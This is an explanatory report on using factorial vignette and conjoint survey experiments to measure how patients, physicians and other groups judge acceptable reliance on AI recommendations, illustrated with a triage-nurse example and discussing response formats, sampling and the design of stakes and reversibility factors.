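# Measuring Disagreement About Acceptable Reliance on AI Decisions with Vignette Experiments

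## Background: acceptable reliance and how a vignette experiment works

Acceptable reliance on an AI system is the degree to which a person judges it right to act on the system's output, given a stated amount of human checking. Suppose a nurse sends a patient home because a triage program recommended it, without examining the patient again. Patients, physicians and software engineers may well disagree about whether the nurse was right to rely on the program.

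A factorial vignette experiment is a survey method for studying such disagreements. The researcher writes short descriptions of invented cases, varies their details at random and asks people to judge them. Comparing the judgments shows which details affected them and whether the effects varied from person to person. Sociologists developed the method in the 1970s to study opinions on matters such as fair pay and social standing.

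### Reliance, trust, adoption and skill

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of court rules on legal AI, follows older research on automation in defining trust as an attitude toward a tool and reliance as the behaviour of acting on its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) brings together earlier studies which likewise found that people accept AI advice despite reservations about its source. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, participants' trust in the system correlated only moderately with their tendency to follow its recommendations (r = 0.425), so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in reliance.

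Adoption is the decision to use a system at all. Williams cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14 to 26 per cent in a year. That figure doesn't measure what they did with the AI's drafts. A lawyer who looks up every citation has adopted the tool but doesn't rely on it much.

Acceptable reliance also differs from skill in using AI advice. Researchers on human–AI decision-making often speak of "appropriate reliance". In the definition that Raees and Papangelis adopt, this is a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. For a given tool and task, Williams reduces this to two rates: how often the user accepts correct output, and how often the user catches incorrect output. Both rates require an answer key, but there is none for acceptable reliance. If a triage program is right in 95 of 100 cases and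 a nurse follows it in one of the other five, the nurse has failed on the measure of skill, yet many people would say the nurse acted reasonably given what was known at the time. A judge who copies an unread AI draft into a ruling, on the other hand, may do something unacceptable even if the draft turns out to be sound.

The word "acceptable" therefore makes the judgment normative, meaning that it concerns what people ought to do. Normative words are hard to avoid in this subject anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance to include cases where people trusted AI "too much without adequate verification or oversight", and somebody has to decide how much is too much. Professional rules sometimes address this question. Under a 2024 American Bar Association ethics opinion, lawyers must verify AI output in proportion to the tool and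 the task, and may verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Williams remarks that such rules concern verification and hardly mention trust, since law regulates conduct and not attitudes. The rules still don't specify how much checking is proportionate in a particular case.

Researchers can put that question to people in a survey, as long as they keep judgments separate from beliefs. Jasso (2006), in *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments*, distinguishes positive beliefs, about how things are, from normative judgments, about how they should be. For example, people answer "How often is the triage program wrong?" with a belief and "Is it acceptable for the nurse to act on it without checking?" with a judgment. Answers to the second kind of question show what people consider acceptable, though most of those people could be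 mistaken.

### Whose judgments

A study could reasonably ask several groups what reliance is acceptable. Users act on the output, as the nurse does. Decision subjects are the people the decision is about, here the patients. Onlookers are neither, though they may pay for the system or vote on its regulation. Domain experts are trained in the relevant field, such as emergency medicine, and AI experts research or build the systems.

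These groups overlap. An emergency physician is a domain expert, may well be a user, and will at some point be a patient. A litigant without a lawyer who drafts a court filing with AI is both the user and the person whose case depends on the result. People in the same profession can also disagree. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* reports a survey of 151 healthcare and IT professionals, grouped by their general attitudes to AI into cautious, enthusiastic and balanced clusters. Six of the 20 medical professionals in the cautious cluster thought that AI could play no role in emergency triage, compared with 1 of 15 and 1 of 47 healthcare providers in the other two clusters. Because the survey measured attitudes to AI in general, it does not show which changes to a case would lead a cautious physician to accept the system's recommendation.

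### One vignette, one change at a time

A vignette is a short description of an invented case that respondents judge. The following one borrows its four categories of urgency from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, where physicians used them to grade an AI system's advice:

> A patient telephones a hospital's advice line and describes symptoms. An AI system sorts callers into four categories: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. It places this patient in the "within weeks" category and gives a 95 per cent probability that this is correct. If the category is wrong, the patient will have some extra days of discomfort. A nurse passes the advice on without checking it.

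Respondents then rate how acceptable it is for the nurse to act in this way, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

A computer picks half of the respondents at random to read "70 per cent" where the others read "95 per cent". The stated probability, or model confidence, is a factor, meaning a feature of the case that the researcher varies, and 70 and 95 per cent are its levels, the values it can take. Suppose the average rating is 6.8 among those who read the higher number and 5.1 among those who read the lower. The respondents differ in age, temperament and experience of hospitals, but random assignment spreads those differences about evenly over the two versions, so only the number differs systematically. Apart from sampling error, then, the change of number caused the gap of 1.7 points.

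The researcher can vary stakes, the harm that a wrong decision would do, in the same way. A separate random draw determines whether a respondent reads about "some extra days of discomfort" or "a life-threatening delay in treatment". Because the two draws are independent, high stakes appear about equally often with 70 and 95 per cent confidence, so the researcher can estimate the effect of each factor separately. The researcher can also check whether the two interact, for instance whether people care more about the system's confidence when a life is at risk. The vignettes can also vary reversibility (how much of the harm someone could undo after finding the error) and domain (such as medicine or law).

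Real cases seldom let a researcher tell which feature people are reacting to, because several features often vary together. For example, the patients with the most to lose may also be the ones the system is least certain about and the ones nurses check most carefully. Invented cases can have the same problem if the researcher changes several things at once. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) gives the example of an experiment on attitudes to immigration that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so nobody could tell from the results which of the three had mattered. Statisticians call features that vary together in this way aliased.

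Aliasing affects almost every question in a general opinion poll. *Patients' views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* surveyed patients aged 18 to 87 in Aachen. Respondents mostly supported AI in diagnosis and treatment planning, but more than three-quarters rejected it in triage. The researchers could only guess at the reason, suggesting that people find triage frightening and poorly understand how it works. That may be right, but triage also differs from diagnosis in its urgency, in the harm an error can do, and perhaps in whether respondents picture a doctor checking the result. The word "triage" brings in all of these differences, and each respondent imagines the details for themselves.

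A vignette can state such details. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, a vignette experiment with a population sample, one factor set out who decides: in some versions the AI collaborates with doctors, who make the decisions, and in others the AI decides independently. Respondents no longer had to guess. (They can still read more into a sentence than the researcher intended. A confidence of 70 per cent might suggest an old or badly built system.)

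People asked directly which features matter to them may not know, or may prefer to give a respectable answer. In *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016) studied what Austrians regard as fair pay for women and men. Asked outright whether women should earn as much as men for the same work, most people would probably have given the answer that social norms demand. So each respondent instead set fair incomes for a series of invented employees who were either all women or all men. Respondents could not see that the study was about gender, and any gap would appear only when the two groups were compared. Similarly, people can easily say that they always want a human to check an AI's decision, but it takes a concrete case to find out whether they still mind going without that check when the worst outcome is a week of itching.

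### Rossi's fictitious families and the vignette universe

*The Application of Factorial Surveys in General Population Samples* (Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues, 2011) traces the method to the American sociologist Peter Rossi's 1951 dissertation on the social standing of households. According to Jasso's *Factorial survey* (2020), the idea of showing respondents descriptions of fictitious families came up in comments on the dissertation by Rossi's adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld. Rossi's contribution was combining the controlled variation of a factorial experiment with the breadth of a social survey. He and his colleagues published the first such studies from 1974 onward, and by the time of Rossi and Nock's *Measuring social judgements* (1982), researchers had applied the approach to family prestige, child abuse, prison reform and distributive justice. A literature review by Edgar Treischl and Tobias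 Wolbring, in the special issue *Vignette Analysis* (edited by Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, 2022), found only a few published applications a year until 2006 and a marked rise afterwards.

Rossi's approach depends on the vignette universe, the set of all cases that the factors and levels can produce. Four factors with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 vignettes; with three levels each, they give 81. The Austrian pay study had one factor with two levels and four with three, which gives 162 vignettes. Universes can be much larger. Smith (1986), in *A Study of Non-Response and Negative Values on the Factorial Vignettes*, describes a welfare module that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, included at Rossi's urging. The descriptions of young families alone varied along ten dimensions and allowed 270,000 combinations.

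The universe of vignettes was too large for anyone to judge in full, so each respondent in the welfare module judged seven vignettes about young families and three about elderly women, and the analysis pooled the answers of about 1,400 people. Because the combinations vary at random, a modest sample of the universe is enough to estimate the average effect of each factor, although rare combinations receive few judgments. Current studies of AI apply the same principle to smaller universes. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), an experiment about using AI for tasks at work, had a universe of 36 vignettes, 32 of them involving AI. Each participant judged eight of those 32, along with some cases without AI.

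Marketing researchers separately developed a similar method, the conjoint experiment, in the early 1970s. Respondents usually see two profiles side by side, each with randomly varied features, and choose one. Hainmueller and colleagues, who made the case for the design in political science, asked Americans to act as immigration officials. Each respondent saw five pairs of immigrants who differed in education, profession, country of origin and other features, chose one from each pair to admit, and then rated both on a scale from one to seven.

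For acceptable reliance, the paired version would show two triage cases and ask in which one it was more acceptable for the nurse to follow the system without checking. This choice reveals priorities well because respondents cannot give every case the same middling score. However, a person who finds both cases outrageous must still pick one, and may pick the same one as a person who finds both perfectly fine. Ratings preserve this difference, which is a good reason to collect them even in a paired design.

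### Four sources of apparent disagreement

Suppose physicians rate unchecked reliance on the triage system 7 on average, and patients rate it 6. At least four things could explain the gap.

- **Baseline disagreement:** one group is more lenient in every case. Patients rate the nurse's conduct one point lower than physicians do, whatever the stakes.
- **Weighting disagreement:** the groups give a factor different weight. Patients are as relaxed as physicians about a rash, but their acceptance drops much further when an error could kill.
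- **Belief disagreement:** the groups assume different facts. Physicians take it for granted that a colleague will look at any dangerous case again, patients assume that nobody will, and the two would agree if they pictured the same hospital.
- **Random answering:** some respondents pick numbers without using the description. Half of the patients are tired of the questionnaire and click anywhere on the scale.

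With invented numbers, all four produce the same average:

| Group | Low stakes | High stakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Patients, stricter in every case | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Patients, giving stakes more weight | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Patients, assuming that nobody looks again | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Patients, half of them answering at random | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Splitting the ratings by stakes, which a factorial design makes possible, separates the stricter patients from those who give stakes more weight. It can't separate weight from belief, because those two rows are identical. To distinguish them, the researcher has to ask respondents what they assumed, or write the missing fact into the vignette and see whether the gap closes. In the last row, half the patients did not read about the stakes and answered at random. Random answers average 5 on this scale regardless of the case, so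 they pull the low-stakes rating down from 9 to 7 but leave the high-stakes rating at 5. The effect of stakes shrinks from four points to two, which makes the patients look as if they cared less about the danger. Equal averages can also hide a difference between groups, since a group that gave 7 to both kinds of case would match the physicians' average exactly while ignoring the stakes.

Careless or confused answers are a problem, especially when they are more common in one group than in another. In a German survey of 1,634 people about fair earnings, Sauer and colleagues found that respondents with less education answered less consistently when they had many vignettes to judge. They warn that when a factor seems to influence one group more than another, the difference may reflect how people cope with the task rather than what they think. Confusion also affected the American welfare vignettes,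 which asked respondents to mark the total weekly income that a family should have. At least once, 283 respondents marked less than the family already received. Smith knew from pretests that the most common cause was people marking the amount of aid they would add instead of the total, though a few respondents may have wanted to punish families they thought undeserving. A respondent who wanted to give a family another 100 dollars a week could therefore be recorded as wanting to take money away.

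## Choosing the judgment to ask for and the people to ask

The response format caused the mistakes in the welfare vignettes. Researchers who study acceptable reliance can choose from at least five formats, and each measures a somewhat different judgment. The table adapts these formats to the nurse who passes on a triage system's advice.

| Format | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Acceptability rating | How acceptable is it for the nurse to pass on the system's advice without checking it? (0 = not at all, 10 = completely) |
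| Forced choice | Hospitals A and B use different triage systems. In which hospital is it more acceptable for the nurse to pass on the advice without checking it? |
| Highest tolerable error rate | Out of 100 callers who need emergency care, how many may the system miss if nurses are to pass on its advice without checking it? |
| Reasonableness | The nurse followed the system's advice and the patient came to harm. Do you agree that a reasonably careful nurse could have made the same decision? (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) |
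| Preferred human control | Who should decide how urgent this call is? (0 = definitely the nurse, 100 = definitely the AI system) |

### Five response formats

A rating measures acceptable reliance most directly, and it shows both how lenient respondents are and how much each factor changes their judgments. The exact wording of the question matters. *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how appropriate it was for an AI healthcare app to make a decision, and on other scales how much they trusted it and how satisfied they were with the outcome. Appropriateness correlated with trust at 0.65 and with satisfaction at 0.56, so neither could replace it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) also used separate scales for an algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and for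 people's trust in it and support for it.

Ratings also depend on whether respondents agree with the AI's output. In *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography*, participants rated a self-driving vehicle's behaviour as much more acceptable when it matched their own decision to turn or wait. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* reports three experiments in which people's opinion of AI verdicts depended on whether the verdicts fitted their moral and political values, over and above their general attitude to AI. A respondent who thinks the caller belongs in the emergency department may therefore give the nurse a low rating for passing on advice the respondent considers wrong, regardless of their views on checking the AI's output. The researcher can ask people which category they would have chosen,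 or describe the symptoms so vaguely that nobody can form a view.

Forced choices show what people would give up. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes a planned British experiment in which people choose six times between two tools that help social workers screen reports about children. The tools differ in transparency, the social worker's role and how many errors of each kind they prevent. Researchers can use the choices to estimate, for example, how many more missed children people would tolerate in exchange for a tool that parents can understand. A seventh choice repeats the first with the two tools swapped, to show how many respondents contradict themselves.

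In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) had Americans choose between pairs of AI programs for handling welfare claims. People had to pick a program even if they preferred a public servant, so their choices don't show whether they accepted either program. In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, a study of office software, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by collecting ratings as well as a choice between two fictional products.

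A hospital can compare the highest tolerable error rate with a system's test results. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, asked Swedish physicians and members of the public how many cases an AI system may miss and how many it may refer unnecessarily, and gave them the human rates for comparison. Both numbers are necessary, because a system that sent everybody to hospital would never miss an emergency. But the answers concern a system's record over many cases, so they don't determine what the nurse should do about one uncertain caller. A respondent can also demand perfection without giving anything up. Researchers can instead ask for a threshold that applies to a single decision. Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) asked cardiologists how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to disregard contradictory AI advice, and the answer was 65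 to 69 per cent.

The reasonableness format comes from law. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied how American jurors would judge a physician who used AI. In their vignettes, an AI system recommends a standard or a nonstandard dose of a chemotherapy drug, the physician accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the patient is harmed. Respondents then rated whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The format is useful because it covers rejection as well as acceptance, and people can also blame a physician for overruling a good system.

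Asking whether a decision was reasonable sets a lower bar than asking whether it was acceptable. Someone may grant that a careful nurse could have skipped the check and still think that the nurse in the vignette should have made it. In the experiment by Tobia and colleagues, the patient's injury probably influenced the answers, but we can't tell by how much because every vignette ended in harm. The researchers also found the same pattern of answers when they asked whether most physicians would have decided the same way, so ratings of reasonableness may partly reflect beliefs about what is common.

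Questions about human control usually place the human and the AI at opposite ends of a scale. In two of their studies, Dong and colleagues asked whether people preferred a public servant (0) or the AI program (100) to handle a welfare application. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, British participants gave an average answer of 45.4, slightly on the human side. An answer of 50 is hard to interpret because the person might not care who decides or might want the two to work together. People can also prefer one side and still find the other perfectly acceptable. It is clearer to ask about specific steps, such as the nurse passing on the advice without checking it, reading the system's reasons first, questioning the patient again, or deciding without the system.

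Most studies of acceptable reliance can sensibly use a rating as the main measure and a question with named steps as a second. Choices and error limits are more useful to a hospital comparing systems, and judgments of reasonableness are more useful to a court.

### Checking as the answer or as part of the case

A question with named steps treats reliance as the outcome. The vignette leaves the amount of checking open, and respondents specify it. Checking can instead be a factor that varies between vignettes. Some respondents read that the nurse passes on the advice without checking it, others read that the nurse questions the patient first, and all rate how acceptable the nurse's action is.

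In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), for example, an algorithm made the final decision in some versions, while in others people then considered its decision case by case. The two versions in the experiment on children's social care differ less, because the social worker has the last word in both. In one, the tool only makes a recommendation, and in the other it makes a preliminary decision that stands unless the social worker overrides it.

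Small differences in what the AI does and when the doctor sees its output can affect patients' trust. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked Germans to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. The doctor used no AI, an AI system that highlighted features of retinal images, or one that also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the system only highlighted features and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust if the doctor looked at the images and the output together, but not if the doctor assessed the images without the AI first.

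The researchers would probably have missed this if they had only asked how much the doctor should check, because the doctor reviewed the suggestion either way. Neither experiment found a significant effect on people's willingness to follow the doctor's advice, so the practical consequences may be small. The drawback of the factor approach is that researchers can only measure the effects of safeguards they thought to include, and some of those turn out to have no effect. Dong and colleagues told some of their British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. The participants believed it, but their preferences did not detectably change.

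When checking is the outcome, the researcher learns how much of it each person wants, including amounts the researcher had not planned to test. However, people lose nothing by asking for more checking, so it helps to state a drawback in the vignette, for instance that each extra check keeps other callers waiting for ten minutes. A study can also combine both approaches. The researcher states what the nurse did, collects a rating, and then asks people who gave a low rating what the nurse would have had to do. Because the stated conduct may influence the second answer, a random part of the sample should get only the open question.

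### Judging for oneself and for others

A vignette can put the respondent in the patient's place or describe a stranger. In *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, a review of research on automated decisions, Langer and Landers (2021) distinguish "second parties", whom a decision targets, from "third parties", who observe its effects. They conclude that people react differently to automated decisions when a human retains some control, and warn that the field's heavy use of vignettes may limit how far its findings generalise.

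The experiments on welfare claims directly compare decision subjects with onlookers. In the first, Americans judged 36 AI programs that were one to six weeks faster than public servants but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more claims. About a fifth of the 506 people who answered from their own perspective were on benefits. In all 36 cases, these claimants were less willing than the others to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points out of 100. In Britain, the gap among 739 people was 5.7 points.

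A gap that appears in every case suggests baseline disagreement, but claimants and non-claimants in the American choice experiment also differed in the weights they gave. Claimants gave speed about half the weight that non-claimants did, and accuracy nearly the same weight. The two groups presumably also differ in income and other ways, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of being subject to the decision. To isolate it, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to read about "you" or about "another patient". Schaffernak and colleagues wrote their vignettes in the first person because earlier research had found that people judge medical AI differently for themselves and for others.

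A study that aims to report the views of decision subjects has to recruit some, because onlookers asked to imagine being affected can misjudge those views. Dong and colleagues asked the remaining participants to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, even though the British participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the United States, but in Britain they were off by a statistically insignificant 0.9. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, did not detectably improve non-claimants' guesses.

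People asked about decisions that affect them will answer partly out of self-interest. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, 76.7 per cent of participants preferred a human to decide on their own job application, although on average they considered AI more impartial. They also thought they would have a better chance with a human, and one wrote that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm."

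### The dignity experiment

Decision subjects usually also learn the outcome of a decision. Formosa and colleagues varied the outcome in a 2 × 2 × 2 experiment on whether people feel they are treated with dignity when AI makes medical decisions. The decision-maker was a "healthcare professional" or an "AI healthcare app", the outcome was favourable or unfavourable, and the decision was a diagnosis or the allocation of a scarce resource. With three diagnostic scenarios (an anxiety disorder, macular disease and skin cancer) and two resource scenarios (a kidney and a ventilator), there were 20 vignettes, each of which put the respondent in the patient's place. The researchers recruited 743 North Americans and excluded 265 who failed at least two of four attention checks. The remaining 478 each judged two or three vignettes.

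The average ratings of how appropriate it was for the human or the AI to make the decision, from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| Decision | Human decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis made | 5.45 | 4.55 |
| No diagnosis made | 5.28 | 3.84 |
| Resource granted | 4.92 | 4.28 |
| Resource withheld | 4.61 | 3.66 |

Participants considered the human more appropriate in all four situations. They also trusted the human more and felt less like an object. An unfavourable outcome lowered the AI's rating by 0.71 points in diagnosis and 0.62 in resource allocation, both statistically significant drops. The human's rating fell by 0.17 and 0.31, and neither drop was significant. Going by the published standard errors, the evidence that an unfavourable outcome lowers the AI's rating more than the human's is modest in diagnosis, where the difference between the two drops is about twice its standard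 error, and weak in resource allocation, where the difference is about the same size as its standard error.

Participants rated how respectful their treatment was from 1 to 5. In diagnosis, they felt better treated by a human than by an AI, both when there was a diagnosis (3.69 against 3.39) and when there was none (3.55 against 3.14), and the outcome made no significant difference. In decisions about who gets a kidney or ventilator, ratings depended on the outcome rather than the decision-maker. Ratings for a human were 3.55 when the resource was granted and 3.06 when it was withheld, compared with 3.37 and 2.80 for the AI.

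The wording of the vignettes makes some of this hard to interpret. The researchers counted a diagnosis as the favourable outcome because it explains the patient's symptoms, but it could also mean that the patient had cancer. One participant felt fairly treated because there was no disease. Such mixed reactions would make outcomes seem less important in diagnosis than they are. An "app" and a "professional" also differ in ways other than one being artificial and the other human. Another participant wrote, "A real doctor should determine that, not an app," but might have objected less to a system that a hospital had tested.

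In six experiments about decisions at work, with 2,794 participants in total, Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found that people who received an unfavourable decision considered AI fairer than a human. The researchers attributed this to AI's apparent lack of emotion, and the advantage shrank when they reminded participants that AI can be biased. The contrast with the medical experiment may arise because fairness is not the same as appropriateness, or because the settings differ. An employee in a dispute may fear a manager's emotions, whereas a patient may want a doctor who feels emotion.

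Vignettes in a study of acceptable reliance are usually better without the outcome, because the nurse has to act before anyone knows it. A researcher who wants to know how hindsight affects the judgment can add the outcome as a separate factor.

### Recruiting groups that can be compared

Random assignment makes the versions of a vignette comparable, but researchers can't randomly assign people to be physicians. A difference between experts and the public may therefore come from who happened to be in each sample.

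The researcher has to decide in advance who counts as an expert. A domain expert should be trained in the field and currently work in it. For telephone triage, this includes emergency physicians and triage nurses, while a dermatologist is closer to an educated layperson. Using a chatbot every day does not make someone an AI expert. The questionnaire should ask everyone about both kinds of expertise, because samples of the public contain experts too. In the dignity experiment, 14 per cent of participants worked in health services. People may also misreport their status to get into a paid survey. Dong and colleagues asked British participants whether they received benefits in both the panel's screening and the questionnaire, and excluded anyone whose answers differed. Researchers can check occupations in the same way.

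Li and colleagues argue that experts, not consumers, should evaluate high-stakes products such as healthcare applications. That makes sense for testing whether a system is safe, but a study of whether the public and experts find the same reliance acceptable needs to ask both groups.

The next choice is between random and convenience samples. In a random sample, every member of a population has a known chance of selection, as when a researcher draws names at random from a register. A convenience sample consists of people who are easy to reach. Arvidsson and colleagues note that earlier studies of AI in healthcare often used convenience samples from online panels. They instead mailed their questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults across Sweden. Schaffernak and colleagues recruited employees studying part-time at a German university, who are likely to be younger and better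 educated than most patients. Many panels fill quotas so that their samples match the population in age, sex and ethnicity, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that members of one panel, Prolific, must be digitally literate to take part. If digitally literate people are more lenient towards AI, these quotas will not correct for it.

Random selection doesn't solve the problem by itself, because many people never reply. In the Swedish survey, 45 per cent of the physicians and 31 per cent of the public replied. The resulting error in a group's average is the share of people who did not reply, multiplied by the difference in average answers between those who replied and those who did not. Suppose physicians who like AI are more likely to reply, so the average rating from those who reply is one point higher than it would have been from the rest. Suppose also that worried members of the public are more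 likely to reply, so the average from the public's replies is one point lower than it would have been from the rest. At the Swedish response rates, the physicians' average would be 0.55 points too high and the public's 0.69 points too low. The survey would then show a gap of 1.24 points even if the two groups' true averages were the same.

Exclusions can have a similar effect. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who completed their survey for failing comprehension checks. If physicians pass such checks more easily, the remaining laypeople will be more heavily selected than the physicians. It helps to report results with and without exclusions, as Tobia and colleagues did, and to give the exclusion rate for each group.

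All groups should read the same text in plain language. If physicians read a more technical version, any difference between their answers and those of other groups could come from the wording. The word "AI" may also cause trouble, because software engineers probably understand it differently from most other people. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replaced it with "data-based tool" after comments in an earlier survey showed that people understood "AI system" in different ways. If the groups speak different languages, translators need to check the scale labels with particular care, since a word for "acceptable" may be slightly more positive in one language than in another.

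Experts also tend to differ from the public in age and gender. Of the 60 cardiologists who stated their gender in the survey by Mahdavi and colleagues, 50 were men. If men gave an average rating of 6.5 and women 5.5, regardless of profession, the cardiologists would average 6.3 and a balanced sample of the public 6.0. To avoid mistaking such a gap for an effect of expertise, the researcher can recruit laypeople with the same mix of age and gender as the experts, or weight the answers to match that mix. But laypeople who also resemble physicians in education, income and enthusiasm for AI no longer represent the public, and matching on these traits removes part of the difference that the study set out to measure.

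When the experts and laypeople in a study come from different countries, researchers need a further sample to separate the effect of expertise from that of nationality. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, compared American laypeople with German physicians, because lay jurors decide malpractice cases in the United States, whereas German courts rely heavily on medical experts. They therefore added a sample of German laypeople. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average leniency is 7 among German physicians, 5.5 among German laypeople and 6 among American laypeople. German physicians are then 1.5 points more lenient than German laypeople, who are half a point stricter than American laypeople. A researcher who had only the German physicians and the American laypeople would see a gap of one point,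 and would underestimate the difference between German physicians and laypeople by a third. Finding out whether that difference is equally large in the United States would require a fourth sample, of American physicians.

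## Varying stakes and reversibility

The stakes of a decision and the reversibility of the harm both affect how much a nurse risks by passing on a triage system's advice unchecked. A check may not be justified if an error would lead only to a few days of itching, or to an infection that antibiotics could still cure completely a day later. It is easier to justify if a delay could cause the caller to lose a leg. To vary the two factors in an experiment, the researcher has to decide which harms to compare and exactly which effects could be reversed.

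### Turning stakes into levels

The most obvious thing to vary is the size of the harm to one person. For the caller, the levels might be some days of discomfort, a week in hospital and death. The vignette should state these outcomes instead of calling the stakes "high" or "low". Three levels are more informative than two because acceptance may fall steadily as the harm grows, or stay level until a life is at risk and then drop sharply, and two levels can't distinguish these patterns.

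The number of people affected needs to be a separate factor. An error may affect a single caller, or a fault in the system may put everyone with the same symptoms in the wrong category. Ten callers who each spend an extra day in hospital lose as much time in total as one caller who spends ten extra days, but respondents may not consider the two outcomes equally bad.

Who bears the harm also matters. A nurse who skips the check saves time, but the caller risks going without treatment. If the system instead sends a healthy caller to the emergency department, much of the harm falls on other patients, who have to wait longer. The stakes of losing a fixed sum of money also vary, since losing 500 pounds is much worse for a person on benefits than for a surgeon.

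Researchers can then check whether respondents perceived the levels as intended. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) compared an application for a home loan with one for a holiday loan. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the stakes at 1.70 for the home loan and 0.38, still slightly above the midpoint, for the holiday loan. But they also thought the bank's criteria, such as income and credit score, were less adequate for judging the holiday loan. Such side effects violate information equivalence, the condition that changing one factor does not change respondents' other assumptions.

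### Stakes within one application

Switching from one use of AI to another changes even more besides the stakes. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked people in the United States and Britain how important it was that they could understand an AI system's decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes applications than for low-stakes ones. However, reviewing parole differs from organising photographs in many other ways, and almost all the applications that allocated scarce resources also had high stakes.

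The researchers therefore wrote high-stakes and low-stakes versions of the same five applications, including vaccine allocation and hiring, and varied scarcity separately. Among 84 participants, high stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49. The samples and levels differed from those in the earlier surveys, so the two estimates for stakes aren't strictly comparable. Still, the drop from 1.5 to 0.85 would be expected if some of the original difference had come from other features of the applications.

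Nussberger and colleagues also varied accuracy between 60 and 90 per cent, and participants considered explanations only slightly less important for the more accurate systems. Other participants placed a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. They favoured accuracy, especially when the stakes were high. So people who want more explanation in serious cases are also more willing to give it up for a correct answer. Neither preference shows whether they would accept a nurse acting on the system's output without checking it.

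In the slider experiments, stakes also had a larger effect when respondents could compare the levels. Stakes shifted the answers by 0.12 standard deviations when each of 112 participants saw both high-stakes and low-stakes versions, but by 0.06 when each of 1,344 participants saw only one level. A respondent who has just read about a death will notice that the next case involves a rash, whereas a real patient usually has only one case to think about. Researchers who show each person several vignettes can randomise their order and analyse the first one separately, since respondents have not yet seen a contrast.

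Physicians may respond to stakes less than expected. *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) predicted that higher clinical risk would lower physicians' confidence in an AI system and their opinion of its effectiveness. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. Some of the 420 American family doctors and internists read about a woman with symptoms of depression who might need an antidepressant. Others read about a woman with symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who might need a specialist referral. The researchers treated the prescription as the riskier decision.

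On the three main questions, physicians in the prescription group gave answers 0.05 to 0.08 points lower on a five-point scale, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The reported p-values are compatible with a modest true drop of up to about 0.3 points. In exploratory analyses, the prescription group had less trust that the system would be consistent (by 0.21 points), saw less benefit in it relative to its risks (0.18) and relied more on their own examination (0.15). These differences are small, and the researchers did not apply the correction for multiple tests that they had used for the main questions.

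The two groups also read about different illnesses and different kinds of decision, so risk may not explain even these small gaps. A cleaner design would describe the same prescription in both versions and say that a mistake would cause mild nausea in one and a dangerous heart rhythm in the other.

### Three meanings of reversibility

The word "reversible" can refer to the harm, the decision or the institution's use of the system. A vignette about telephone triage could express each of these as follows:

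| What someone can reverse | Sentence for the vignette |
|---|---|
| The harm | If the category is wrong, treatment a week later will still cure the caller completely. |
| The decision | A caller who disagrees with the category can have a doctor reconsider it on the same day. |
| The institution's use of the system | The hospital has kept enough trained nurses to stop using the system at any time. |

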